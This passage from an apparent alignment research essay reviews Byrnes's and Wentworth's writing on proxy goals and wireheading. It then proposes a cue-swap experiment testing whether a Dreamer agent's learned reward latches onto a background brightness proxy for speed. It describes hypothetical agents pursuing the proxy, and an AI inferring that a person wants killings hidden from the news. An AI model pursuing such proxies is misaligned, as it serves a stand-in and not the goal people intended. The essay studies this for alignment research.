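*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021) adds a prediction about timing, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers". Once a concept predicts the reward well, little error remains to drive further learning, so the first good predictor tends to stay. Image reconstruction may teach Dreamer to represent a large background before a thin leg, which would give a background proxy a head start. By the linear calculation, this head start should last only if the proxy is almost perfect. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance in reward unexplained, and that error keeps shifting weight towards speed.

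In *Perils*, Byrnes considers stopping updates to an agent's desires so that it doesn't learn to exploit flaws in the reward function. He warns that the result would depend on the path training took. For Dreamer, this suggests that freezing the reward head early could preserve a proxy that later training would have removed.

Byrnes bases these predictions on how such an algorithm should work and on examples from human psychology, not on experiments with distractors. Both 2021 posts cite MuZero as an existing agent of roughly this kind, and in one of them he says that he doesn't keep up with the reinforcement-learning literature. His design is closer to Dreamer than to MuZero in that its world model learns to predict sensory input. But unlike a trained Dreamer agent, his AI uses its value function to choose plans and keeps learning while in use. A wrong value could therefore affect its behaviour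 more directly, but new rewards could also correct it.

### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) is about the latent variables in a person's model of the world. People care about things they infer, such as whether someone else is happy, and they want that person to be happy, not just look happy. Wentworth asks which variables in the environment, or in an AI's own model, correspond to the ones a person cares about. Some of the things a person cares about may correspond to nothing, such as the happiness of ghosts.

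In his opening example, an AI shows a person pictures from possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world low when news pictures show mass graves but overlooks killings that don't appear in the pictures. The AI may conclude that the person wants killings to stay out of the news.

For image-based agents, the argument implies that more pictures of the same kind won't help if the intended feature and a proxy can't be told apart in them. It also gives some reason for optimism, because Wentworth expects at least some concepts, such as "tree", to correspond to real patterns that a very different mind would also find useful for prediction. Speed is probably such a concept, since a model needs it to predict where the cheetah will be next. A good world model should therefore represent speed, although the reward head may still use the lamp.

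Cheetah Run avoids the hardest part of Wentworth's problem, working out what a person meant, because the simulator defines speed exactly and computes the reward from it. His post analyses an idealised Bayesian decision-maker that stands in for a human, and does not mention any reinforcement-learning agent. Distractor benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about whether he is right.

### Swapping the cue

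A direct test would train agents with a background cue that tracks reward to a chosen degree, then change the cue without changing the task. On Cheetah Run, the cue could be the brightness of a strip along the top of the image,

$$p=c\,x+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,n,$$

where $x$ is the cheetah's speed, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, and $n$ is independent noise on the same scale. Separate agents would train with correlations $c$ of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 1. Half of them would also have a driving video in the rest of the background, to make speed harder to encode. The reward would depend only on speed.

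The noise should drift slowly. If it changed every frame, the model could average it out over several frames and recover the speed more accurately than the chosen correlation implies.

After training, the experimenter freezes the agent and renders each recorded episode twice, with identical movements and actions. One version keeps the original strip and the other uses the strip from a faster or slower episode. The experimenter replaces the strip in every frame because the latent state includes a memory of earlier frames. The experimenter then takes three measurements.

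- **Reward head.** The true reward is the same in both versions, so any change in the prediction is an error. Let $C$ be the average change when the strip goes from slow to fast and the movement stays the same, and let $S$ be the average change when the movement goes from slow to fast and the strip stays the same. The cue's share is $C/(C+S)$.
- **Value head.** The same calculation applies, with one complication. If the actor responds to the strip, the true value changes too. The experimenter therefore also has to run the agent from the same state with each strip and compare the predicted values with the rewards it actually earns.
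- **Behaviour.** The experimenter measures whether the strip changes the actor's torques and the cheetah's speed.

Testing the frozen actor can't show whether the agent would choose brightening the strip over running, because in training it could brighten the strip only by running. A further test would change the simulator so that the strip also brightens when the cheetah rears up on the spot. A new actor would then train in this simulator, with the frozen reward head's predictions as its reward. If it learned to rear up instead of running, the learned reward would favour a bright strip strongly enough to change the agent's goal.

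The experiment also needs two controls. Agents trained with $c=0$ show how much a swap disturbs the predictions when the strip never carried any information. A probe for speed, trained on frames with random strips, shows whether the swap changes the speed encoded in the latent state. If it does, the error begins in the encoder, and the reward head may be relying on speed as it should but receiving the wrong value.

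### What each result would mean

| Reward head responds to the swap | Value head responds to the swap | Behaviour | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Unchanged | The heads ignore the cue, even if the latent state stores it |
| No | Yes | Unchanged | The value head has learned its own shortcut |
| No | No | Changed | The actor uses the cue directly |
| Yes | No | Unchanged | The reward head uses the cue, but the value head relies on other features, such as posture |
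| Yes | Yes | Unchanged | Both heads use the cue, but the actor learned to run without it |
| Yes | Yes | The cheetah falls | The agent has a capability failure, and its learned reward is also wrong |
| Yes | Yes | A new actor brightens the strip without running | The learned reward favours a proxy, and an agent that optimises it pursues the proxy |

Comparing agents with and without the video would test the poor-encoding explanation. In the linear example, at a correlation of 0.9, the cue's share in the reward head is 0 if the latent state encodes speed perfectly, 0.32 if the noise variance is 0.1, and 0.83 if it is 1. If the share rises with the video, and rises most in agents that encode speed worst, poor encoding is probably responsible. If the share is just as high on clean images where speed is easy to read from the latent state, another explanation is more likely, such as the order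 in which the model learned the features.

With a correlation of 1, the training rewards do not favour speed over the strip. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that their approach may need different assumptions if no available training level separates the proxy from the goal. The outcome could then vary widely between seeds, as it did in the experiments on colour and shape, so the test needs many seeds. Five correlations, two backgrounds and 20 seeds per setting would take 200 training runs.
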